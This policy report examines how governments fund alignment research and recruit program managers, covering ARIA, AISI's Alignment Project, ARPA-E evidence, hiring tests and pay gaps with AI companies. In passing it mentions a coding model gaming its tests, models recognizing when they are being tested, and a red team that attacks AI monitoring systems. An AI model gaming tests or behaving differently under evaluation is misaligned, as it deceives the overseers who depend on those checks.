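# Recruiting program managers and researchers with alignment expertise into government

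## What a government program manager for alignment research does

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Several governments fund it, mostly through grants to universities, charities and companies, and they need officials who understand the research well enough to spend the money sensibly. A program manager is the official who designs a research funding program, chooses the projects, and steers or stops them. ARIA, a British research funding agency, calls this job "programme director".

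Alignment research exists because developers train an AI system on examples and rewards rather than writing out its behavior line by line, and the system may learn something other than what they meant. A coding model rewarded for passing tests, for instance, can learn to pass them without writing correct code. *Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides the field into two questions: how to prevent an AI system from taking dangerous actions even when it attempts them, and how to design one that does not attempt them. Nobody knows yet which approaches to either question will work, and a method that works on current models may fail on stronger ones. A funder therefore depends on research taste, the ability to judge before results exist which questions and approaches are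 likely to prove valuable.

### The public bodies and their roles

AISI gives grants and does its own research. Its *About* page lists £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The staff test leading AI systems before and after release, and study alignment alongside subjects such as cyber attacks. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays outside teams to do research instead of running its own laboratories. Its main program in this area is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

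The United States has two large funders that can support alignment research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities for high-risk research with possible military uses, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays mainly universities for basic research. The Commerce Department's AI testing center does its own technical work and is not mainly a grant-maker. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its job is to assess the safety of new AI products, and it has a small budget and no permanent director.

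The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is mainly a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models. An alignment researcher who joined it or CAISI would spend more time checking companies' models and claims than choosing among grant proposals.

### From idea to result under the ARPA model

The ARPA model takes its name from DARPA, which was called ARPA when it was founded in 1958. Under this model, an agency hires a technical expert for a few years, gives them a budget and a great deal of freedom, and lets them build a program around one goal. Outside teams do the research. The manager sets their technical targets, moves effort from one line of work to another and cuts projects that are failing. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes ARIA's system as drawing on this model, and Safeguarded AI is a fairly complete example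 of it in use.

The program began with a thesis that David Dalrymple, the programme director, published in early 2024. It proposed that powerful AI should run things like energy networks only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks proposed actions against mathematical guarantees of safety. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write down a good enough mathematical model of the world for such guarantees to mean much. Dalrymple's judgment about which approach to pursue changed which projects could win before anyone read a proposal, because a team with a promising idea about, say, detecting deception in chatbots had little reason to apply.

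Dalrymple then split the problem into technical areas, each with its own calls for proposals. The first covered the mathematical tools, the second covered the machine learning needed to use them, and the third covered applications such as clinical trials. Writing a call takes technical judgment because the manager has to guess which pieces separate teams can build and whether those pieces will fit together.

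ARIA has a written procedure for choosing projects. In the main review, the programme director and at least three other experts, at least two of them from outside the agency, read each proposal. The reviewers score it against set criteria, but their final scores "are not numerical sums or averages", and no outside reviewer can advance or reject a proposal. The director weighs the reviews, assembles a portfolio and defends it at a formal meeting, and ARIA's chief executive gives the final approval. If the director has a conflict of interest, a colleague leads the decision and the director takes no part in it.

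A grant panel that works by arithmetic does this differently. One set of rules on the UK government's procurement site, Contracts Finder's *Evaluation Criteria and marking of applications*, has assessors score proposals from 1 to 10 on each criterion and then weight the scores by fixed percentages. Many panels also average the scores of several reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 7, 7 and 7, and give another 10, 9 and 1. The averages are 7 and about 6.7, so a panel with money for one project funds the first. An ARPA-style manager would want to know the reason for the 1. If the third reviewer has found a fatal error, the proposal is dead. If that reviewer just thinks the whole approach is unfashionable, the manager may well fund it. ARIA says that it expects proposals to "spike", meaning to be very strong on some criteria and weak on others, and averaging tends to bury exactly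 those. (The NSF sits somewhere in between: outside reviewers rate proposals, and a program officer then recommends awards with the ratings in hand.)

A manager with poor judgment, or with friends in the field, can do more damage than one bad reviewer on a panel of five. This is presumably why ARIA checks its directors for conflicts of interest and requires them to justify their choices at a meeting. Whether managers with this much freedom pick better research than panels do is an empirical question.

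Once projects are funded, the manager sets milestones. In Safeguarded AI's current cybersecurity work, teams build software components with machine-checked proofs of their key security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA reviews new applications quarterly and reserves the right to fund none of them.

A program manager's judgment shows most plainly in the decision to stop work. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI, and had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple cancelled the competition. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the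 capabilities he had meant to fund would arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

No scoring system could have produced that result, because it did not depend on the quality of the proposals. All of them might have been excellent answers to a question that was no longer worth £18 million. However, the account is ARIA's own, and nobody can know what the winning team would have built. The director's forecast might have been wrong, in which case the program lost a part it needed.

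Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program from the start, took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million into the mathematical tools and redirects the program toward making software and infrastructure harder to attack. She also drops the hope of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The program ends in late 2027, so it has no final results yet.

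### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project is the clearest case of public funding specifically for alignment research, and it splits the program manager's job among several people. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants, new partners, and a new total of £27 million. Individual grants normally run from £50,000 to £1 million. The average would be £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, but AISI's statements differ on whether all of it has been awarded. In February AISI described the sum as available, and its *The Alignment Project* page later described it as awarded.

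The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Under the procedure in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the choice went through these steps:

1. After a check on eligibility, AISI experts called Research Sponsors judged a short expression of interest from each applicant. They kept 101.
2. A sponsor worked with each shortlisted applicant for about three or four weeks on the research question, the methods and the budget.
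3. A separate panel reviewed the full proposals. The sponsors could not sit on it, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias".
4. A selection board made the funding decisions.

The first stage removed roughly seven in eight applications, and the later stages removed about four in ten of the rest. Most of the selection was therefore based on the shortest documents, and the timetable in AISI's *How to apply* allowed only one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. With so little time and text, an assessor relies heavily on a trained sense of which ideas are promising. An assessor without that sense would probably favor famous names and familiar topics.

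In the second step, a sponsor can also exercise taste by turning a vague but interesting idea into a proposal that survives review. After that the process is more conventional. Proposals had to pass all five of AISI's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (roughly, whether anyone could use the results) and the capacity of the team. A brilliant piece of theory with no visible use might fail there, whereas at ARIA a director could argue for it. AISI also seems to control running projects less tightly than ARIA does. It pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, and sponsors may hold check-in meetings. If a project cannot be completed, AISI may end the funding or ask for part of it back after a formal review.

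The assessors had to compare very different projects, as the winners show. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in plain language that people can inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, how an AI system's behavior depends on what it remembers or forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project by Benjamin Van Roy on a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. There is no common measure for comparing these projects, and few people can say whether the economics project is a better use of half a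 million pounds than the training method.

The funders include companies that make the systems under study. The UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services alongside public bodies such as ARIA and charities such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence selection and only funds more of the projects that had already passed review. That is plausible given how late OpenAI joined. But AISI's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon were partners from the launch. There is no public sign that either company used its scoring to favor or block a project.

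Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which AISI says guides the project's direction and research focus. A different board makes the funding decisions, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onward, so the overlap is not evidence of anything improper. It does show that the field is so small that the people best able to judge alignment proposals are often the ones writing them.

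AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Three kinds of staff

Program managers choose and steer other people's research, while in-house researchers do their own. At AISI, in-house researchers run tests and experiments, and the alignment team also supports grant applicants, so one person may do both jobs. Leaders set the priorities, appoint the program managers and researchers, and answer to ministers or to Congress. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, while its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The three roles call for different résumés. A good experimenter may have little interest in reading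 800 proposals, and a leader can manage with less research taste if their staff have it.

Suppose that a US agency wants to hire a program manager from a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The hypothetical candidate earns $350,000 a year, owns $2 million of company stock, and will receive another $1.2 million of stock in equal portions over the next three years if she stays. The agency offers her two years at about $200,000 a year. Before making the offer, it has to define a post that calls for research judgment and find a way to test for it. It then has to deal with the pay gap and consider whether two years is long enough to run a program. Borrowing her from another employer might avoid some of these problems, but she would have loyalties to both that employer and the agency. Unless she sells her stock,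 she could be kept out of decisions that affect her old company. Political appointees may have to approve her, and can change their minds. If she plans to return to industry, whether she takes the job could depend on the rules about what former officials may do.

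## Defining the post and testing candidates for research judgment

An agency that wants research judgment in its funding decisions can hire a researcher who has it, or hire a skilled administrator and rely on outside reviewers for it. The agency needs to choose before it advertises the post, because a job notice that stresses management experience will attract different people than one that stresses original research.

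### Researcher or administrator

Much of the work in a grant program needs no research taste. It includes writing the rules, checking budgets, signing contracts, chasing late reports and answering complaints from rejected applicants. An experienced official will usually do these tasks better than a researcher straight from a laboratory, and will cost less. Outside reviewers can also cover more ground than one person, which matters when proposals range as widely as those to the Alignment Project. The EU AI Office already has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support its supervision of AI companies, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission appoints them for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia.

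The evidence on how well one can rely on other people's judgment of research is mixed, and most of it comes from medicine. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) reviews several studies of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Li and Agha found, over nearly 30 years of grants, that reviewers' scores predicted some of the differences in later publications and citations. Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same grants and found that the scores were predictive only at the very top of the range. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers mark down novel proposals, which is a concern for a field as unsettled as alignment.

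Reviewers also do only part of the job. They do not choose a program's goal, and nobody had asked them whether ARIA's £18 million competition was still worth running before Dalrymple cancelled it. Somebody also has to choose the reviewers, notice when one is writing outside their field, and decide what to do when they disagree. An administrator who cannot follow the technical argument will tend to rely on the average score.

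IFP, an American think tank that works on science policy, wants agencies to hire talented program officers and let them make funding decisions. It also recommends trying "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer push through a proposal that the others dislike. Golden tickets would suit an agency that has only an administrator, because the reviewer can be the one who believes in the proposal.

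### Evidence from ARPA-E

The best data on individual discretion come from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US Department of Energy runs on DARPA's model. Its program directors serve three years at a time. ARPA-E collects outside reviewers' scores for every full proposal, but the directors need not follow them. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the directors' choices with those a panel would have made from the same scores.

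Goldstein and Kearney gathered 1,216 proposals to 33 programs from 2009 to 2015. A typical proposal had three reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, and ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals. For each program, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won on average score alone. If a director had selected nine proposals, for example, they called any winner outside the nine highest averages "promoted".

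Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. If the directors had drawn lots, about 69% would have been, so they agreed with the reviewers to some extent. Each extra point of average review score was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with about 47 percentage points under strict ranking by score.

The directors leaned toward proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. Once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for a proposal's highest score, its lowest score made almost no difference to whether it was funded. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose the ones reviewers disagreed about, though this pattern weakened when the analysis left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. Several directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Proposals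 with the word "creative" in a review were more likely to be funded than others with the same average score, but the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and was one of 15 that the researchers tested, so the link may be due to chance.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on the results Goldstein and Kearney could count. The differences below adjust for program, award size and organization type. The margins are rough 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

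| Result by early 2016 | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 6 points lower (margin of 15 either way) |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 3 points higher (margin of 23) |
| Private funding, a new company, a product or similar | 32% | 3 points higher (margin of 17) |

The margins of error are wide enough to hide a sizable advantage or disadvantage. Projects whose harshest review fell below the line were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The table has 15 comparisons, so one chance finding would not be surprising, but this result would also fit the idea that the harshest reviewer is sometimes right.

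A larger problem is that nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have performed, and they might have done better than the promoted projects. The working paper also hasn't been formally peer reviewed, and Kearney discloses that he invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) examines how ARPA-E manages projects after they start. Most public grant programs leave their projects alone, but ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, shrink it, or give it more money or time. On average, the 165 projects in the paper started with a plan for 2.2 years and $2.14 million and finished after 2.7 years and $2.38 million, an increase of about six months and 11% in funding. These averages combine projects that directors cut short with projects that they extended, and they leave out anything still running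 at the end of 2015, so the true extensions were probably longer.

Directors can also stop a stalled project quickly, as Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* describes. The averages do not show whether they stopped the right projects. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the directors' authority and active management help create the conditions for success but do not ensure it.

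### From energy to alignment

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues identify three conditions that suit the ARPA model. The research should serve a mission, the technology should be at the start of its "S-curve", and the existing innovation system should be inefficient. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort spent on it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology matures.

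Alignment research has a mission and is surely early in its development. The inefficiency condition is harder to assess. AI companies already pay for some alignment research because customers want models that follow instructions. A public program manager probably adds most where companies have little reason to spend, such as on independent ways of checking their safety claims.

Energy and alignment research differ most in how progress can be measured. ARPA-E's program on batteries for electric cars aimed for a cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour when a typical battery system cost $800 to $1,200, so anyone could later check whether a project had met the target. Alignment has no comparable number, and good test results can mislead because a model may recognize when it is being tested. Patents and new companies are weak evidence that a method makes AI safer, and publication counts mostly measure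 activity. Even in energy, people disagree about what to count. An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that a study of the agency's startups had wrongly left out companies that grew out of university research.

So the finding that promoted projects did as well as the others does not easily apply to alignment. The finding about how directors behave probably applies better. Technical experts with this much freedom, in an agency that encourages risk, will back ideas that divide the reviewers, and alignment researchers disagree at least as much as battery researchers do.

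Apart from the change of field, the evidence is limited because all of ARPA-E's directors were technical experts, so the data cannot show whether an expert chooses better than an administrator would with the same freedom. Goldstein and Kearney also had too few decisions from each director to tell whether some had better taste than others. Their results are a decent reason to let an expert overrule reviewers, but a much weaker reason to give up a lot to hire someone with better taste. The case for doing that rests mainly on decisions reviewers don't make, such as what the program is for and when to give up on part of it.

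An agency that plans to fund the proposals a review panel ranks highest should therefore hire the administrator and focus on finding good reviewers, since that job would make little use of the research judgment of the hypothetical candidate from the AI company. If the agency wants someone to choose a research direction and change it as the field develops, it needs that researcher, and should give her an administrator to handle the contracts.

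### Testing for taste

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for research taste in its job advertisements for in-house researchers, whose requirements overlap with a program manager's. Its 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, for a team that studies whether tests of AI systems remain reliable, requires scientists to have "good research taste", which AISI defines as the ability to identify what is important, choose productive directions and avoid dead ends. Scientists must also be able to write concise research proposals and find flaws in claims about safety. The advertisement does not require research taste of engineers on the same team, and it accepts blog posts as well as papers from both groups as evidence of good work.

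The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies more on formal credentials in its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, also from 2026, for a team that attacks the safeguards on AI systems. It looks for peer-reviewed publications at leading machine learning conferences or in journals, and for candidates who can bring their own research ideas. A publication record is easy to check, but it also reflects a person's co-authors and access to computing power, and AI companies keep a lot of good work private. The hypothetical candidate might have done excellent research but be unable to show much of it.

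For both posts, AISI lists a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioral interview and a final interview with senior leaders. The advertisements do not explain what happens in the research interview. An agency hiring a program manager could use several different exercises for it. There seems to be no published evidence that any of them predicts who will fund good research, so the argument for each depends on how closely it resembles the job.

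A written program proposal comes closest. The agency could ask for four pages on how the candidate would spend £10 million over three years: what she would try to achieve, which popular approaches she would refuse to fund, and what early result would make her stop. Experts would then challenge the plan in a live discussion with her. ARPA-E develops its programs in much this way, and *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this "pressure testing". The discussion matters more now that an AI model can draft a respectable four pages. AISI lets applicants use AI as a tool, as long as their examples are true and come from their own experience. Assessors may prefer plans that match their own views, so the agency should include at least one whose views differ from the others'.

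A critique of a flawed paper is a cheaper test and is easier to mark. Every candidate gets the same paper, which contains a serious error the agency already knows about. A good candidate finds the error and can say whether the paper's main idea still holds. Research judgment also requires backing promising work, and some excellent critics never back anything. Asking which follow-up experiment the candidate would fund helps to identify these critics.

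References usually come from friends, so it is more useful to call a researcher who has argued against the candidate's approach and ask whether the candidate describes opposing views fairly and has ever backed a strange idea that turned out well. Praise from an opponent is very informative, although in such a small field the referee may want a grant from the candidate next year. Criticism is harder to interpret because the referee may be competing for the same money.

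A blind ranking of old proposals that is short enough for an interview gives an agency very little information about a candidate's research judgment, though it looks like the most objective test. The agency removes the names and dates from proposals whose results it knows and asks the candidate to rank them by promise.

Suppose two candidates each rank ten proposals, and the agency compares their lists with a ranking by how useful the work turned out to be. Ten proposals make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Candidate A puts 31 pairs in the right order and candidate B puts 27. A random ordering would get 22.5 pairs right on average, at least 27 about 24% of the time, and at least 31 about 8% of the time. The 45 pairs are weaker evidence than 45 independent judgments would be, because misplacing one proposal can put as many as nine pairs in the wrong order.

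Suppose A really is the better judge. Over a very long test, she would order 70% of pairs correctly and B would order 60%. If each judges quality with independent, bell-shaped errors, B will still beat A on roughly a quarter of ten-proposal tests. With 20 proposals, B does at least as well about one time in six. The test needs around 50 proposals for A to come out ahead 19 times in 20, and would need about 200 if the gap between them were half as large.

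No candidate will read 200 proposals for a job interview. The agency also knows results only for funded proposals, and a well-read candidate will recognize some of them. Ten proposals are still useful as material for a conversation. The agency can ask each candidate which placement she is most sure of and why, and give that answer more weight than the score.

### The EU AI Office's search for a scientific adviser

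The EU AI Office took about two years to appoint its lead scientific adviser, and early on, people argued about whether the job needed an outside scientist. The plan the Commission unveiled in May 2024 called for the Office's head to work under the adviser's guidance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. By mid-June, the Commission had filled all the leading posts except those of the adviser and the head of the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

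The Commission looked first among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. It does not appear to have explained why in public, and Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*, refers only to "internal political dynamics". The Commission may have preferred an insider because such a person would have known its procedures, could have started sooner, and was unlikely to own shares in an AI company. Another possible reason is its bad experience with an outsider. It chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as chief economist in 2023, but she withdrew after President Macron and others objected to the choice of a non-European (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*).

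Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office's adviser should be a scientist from outside the EU institutions. They argued that the adviser would influence whom the Office hired, and that good scientists would not join without a well-qualified leader. They thought it very unlikely that the institutions already employed a suitable researcher, and noted that the British and American institutes had recruited from DeepMind and OpenAI.

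They were right about the existing staff. In October 2024 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had found no suitable internal candidate and would open the post to outsiders. Their claim about recruitment holds up less well. A year later the Office still had no adviser but had hired Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A respected scientist in the post might still have attracted more people like them, or kept the two employees who left for AISI in 2025.

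The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notice gave outsiders four weeks to apply, from 15 November to 13 December. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024), published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the requirements as EU citizenship, a degree, a working knowledge of two EU languages and at least 15 years of professional experience. The 15-year rule does not test research judgment, and it is an odd fit for a job about testing general-purpose AI. It required people to have started work by 2009, about eight years before researchers invented the design behind today's language models, and would have excluded many of the people who know those models best.

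Dozens of people applied anyway, but Kroet found the post still empty in May 2025. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August. Transformer reported that the Office's hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. In December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the adviser's post was still vacant. To head the safety unit, the Commission picked Delescluse, a digital policy specialist with two decades of experience.

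Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, now holds the adviser's post. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* links his appointment to the start of enforcement in August 2026, more than a year and a half after applications closed. He works on verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system with some randomness will stay within set limits. This is closer to the original idea behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI than to the everyday testing of chatbots. The Commission eventually hired an outside scientist, though from a university rather than a frontier AI company. The Office had no lead scientific adviser for at least the first four months that the rules on general-purpose models applied.

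## Making a pay offer against frontier AI companies

A professor considering a post at the EU AI Office can compare its salary with a university's, while a researcher at a frontier AI company may earn twice the salary a government offers and may also receive stock worth more than their company salary. Public employers can raise a salary in several ways, but they have almost no way to replace stock.

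### What comparable jobs pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its pay in unusual detail. In an advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026, it sought researchers for its Control Red Team, who attack the monitoring systems that companies use to catch misbehaving AI models. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $87,000 to $193,000 at October 2026 exchange rates. The EU AI Office offers less, with salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in its 2025 job postings, according to Transformer. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales for the lack of room to go higher.

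The US government pays most of its professional staff on the General Schedule. Congress caps pay on that scale at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the salary scale for senior political appointees. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, puts Level IV at $197,200. The same cap applies in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which covers its staff around Dallas: the last three of the top grade's ten steps all pay $197,200. So the hypothetical candidate's offer of about $200,000 is roughly the most an agency can pay in an ordinary post. For senior scientific posts, OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* allows up to $228,000, or $209,600 at agencies without a certified system for appraising staff in those posts.

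The companies' salaries start well above this. OpenAI advertises its *Researcher, Alignment* post at $295,000 to $500,000 plus stock, and a related post on overseeing AI systems at $250,000 to $445,000 plus stock. Anthropic advertises its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post at $350,000 to $500,000, again before stock. A job board's copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) lists a single figure of $350,000, which is also the salary assumed for the hypothetical candidate.

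| Employer and job | Date of figures | Yearly salary | Company stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, advertised posts | 2025 | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | None |
| AISI, research engineer or scientist | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$193,000) | None |
| US government, ordinary scale | 2026 | Up to $197,200 | None |
| US government, senior scientific post | 2026 | $151,661–$228,000 | None |
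| OpenAI, research program manager for alignment | June 2026 | $162,000–$240,000 | Yes, amount not advertised |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | November 2026 | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes, amount not advertised |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes, amount not advertised |

An agency that wants program managers with research taste has to compete with researchers' pay. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* post lists writing project plans, running meetings, chasing decisions and helping researchers get unstuck, but not choosing which research to fund. The job resembles that of the administrator who handles a government program's contracts. An agency that compared only job titles would wrongly conclude that its pay was competitive, because $197,200 is near the middle of OpenAI's range for a research program manager.

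EU salaries are worth more than they look because staff pay no national income tax on them, only an EU tax that Transformer describes as minimal. Suppose an official earning $120,000 loses 20% in deductions, while someone at a private company in Brussels loses 45% to tax and social contributions. The official keeps $96,000, and the private employee would need a salary of about $175,000 to keep as much. These rates are illustrative, but at any plausible rates, take-home pay at the AI Office would still be far below that at a frontier AI company.

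### Why stock matters more than salary

Companies usually grant stock as restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to give an employee shares on set dates if she still works there. The shares vest, or become hers, in portions over several years. An employee who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest.

Stock-based pay can be much larger than salary. At OpenAI, it averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That is three times the top salary for the company's alignment researchers. A few very large packages probably raise the average, so a typical researcher may receive much less.

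Competition between companies has driven these packages up. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that Meta began offering senior people at rival companies hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. More than 20 OpenAI employees moved to Meta, and OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few of them worth millions. It also told staff that it would drop its six-month wait before new employees' stock begins to vest. A company with the means to do this can also do it when a government agency tries to hire its staff.

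Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives an idea of how much its staff still stand to earn. The company had $23.7 billion of RSU costs left to record as of June 2026, mostly for units that vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* puts the headcount at 5,300 at the end of September, which works out to about $4.5 million per employee. This figure is rough, since people other than employees hold some of the units and senior staff surely hold more than junior staff. Still, it suggests that the $1.2 million of unvested stock assumed for the hypothetical candidate is fairly modest.

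Many early employees also hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's outstanding options at the end of June were worth about $98 billion more than the cost of exercising them, and only about half of that value had vested.

Stock can also rise in value much faster than a salary. In April 2026, Anthropic let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell shares at $25.91 each. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading in November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anyone who had kept their shares in April then held stock worth about 3.7 times the April price, before tax.

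The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but it did not turn all of the employees' stock into cash. According to IBTimes UK, some holders could sell or transfer up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's annual results. A researcher with $2 million of vested stock under those terms could at first sell only $200,000 of it, so she might still need her salary to pay a mortgage.

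### What the hypothetical candidate gives up

Under the assumed figures, the candidate's salary would fall from $350,000 to about $200,000 a year. She has $1.2 million of stock still to vest over three years, and she would keep the stock that has already vested.

| | She resigns | She takes leave and her stock keeps vesting |
|---|---|---|
| Salary lost over two years | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Unvested stock lost | $1,200,000 | $0 |
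| Total | $1,500,000 | $300,000 |

Whether her stock can legally keep vesting while she works for the government is a separate question, and the difference between the columns shows how much depends on it.

Of the stock counted in the $1.5 million, $800,000 would have vested during her two years in government and $400,000 in the third year. She loses the $400,000 because she resigned rather than because she was away. If she had planned to leave the company after two years anyway, the government job costs her $1.1 million.

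The sum also leaves out some things that could change it a lot, including the new stock the company would have given her. Suppose it would have granted her $400,000 of stock at the start of each year, vesting evenly over four years. She would miss $800,000 of grants, of which $300,000 would have vested by the end of her government term.

The amount she would forfeit depends on the share price. A 17% rise, the size of Anthropic's first-day gain over its listing price, would add about $200,000, or a year of her government salary, to the value of her unvested stock. If the price fell by half, she would forfeit $600,000 instead of $1.2 million. An employee who expects her company to do well will value her stock at more than its current price, and people who work at frontier AI companies are presumably more optimistic about them than most investors are.

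Tax makes the loss smaller, because she would have owed income tax on both the salary and the stock. At an assumed combined rate of 45%, $1.5 million before tax is $825,000 after tax, which is still more than four years of the government salary before tax.

### Ways to raise the offer

To make up the whole $1.5 million through salary, the agency would have to pay her $950,000 a year. No US pay authority comes close to that without the President's approval. The table gives the main routes for the United States and the United Kingdom.

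| Route | Legal basis | Ceiling in 2026 | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's technical allowance | Pay powers that the UK government delegates to departments | £145,000 on the advertised scale, including base salary | Not named in the advertisement |
| US senior scientific post | Section 5376 of title 5, US Code | $228,000 | The agency, within the number of posts OPM allows it |
| DARPA's personnel authority | Section 4092 of title 10, US Code | $228,000 in basic pay for most posts, and $379,650 for up to five | The Secretary of Defense, in practice through DARPA |
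| US critical position pay | Section 5377 of title 5, US Code | $253,100, or more if the President agrees in writing | OPM, after consulting the White House budget office |
| US recruitment incentive | Section 5753 of title 5, US Code | Normally 25% of salary for each year of agreed service | The agency |
| ARIA's own pay | Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 | None in the Act | ARIA |

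The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays each salary as a base plus a technical allowance. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the allowance makes up nearly half of the £145,000 total. The level below differs only in its allowance. AISI places these jobs outside the usual pay framework for the civil service's digital specialists because, it says, they require deep expertise in AI safety. For many years, a civil service salary of £150,000 or more needed approval from a Treasury minister, which may be why the scale stops just short of that.

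AISI pays a 28.97% pension contribution on an employee's base salary but nothing on the allowance. At the top level, the contribution is about £21,600 a year. It would be about £42,000 if AISI paid it on the full £145,000.

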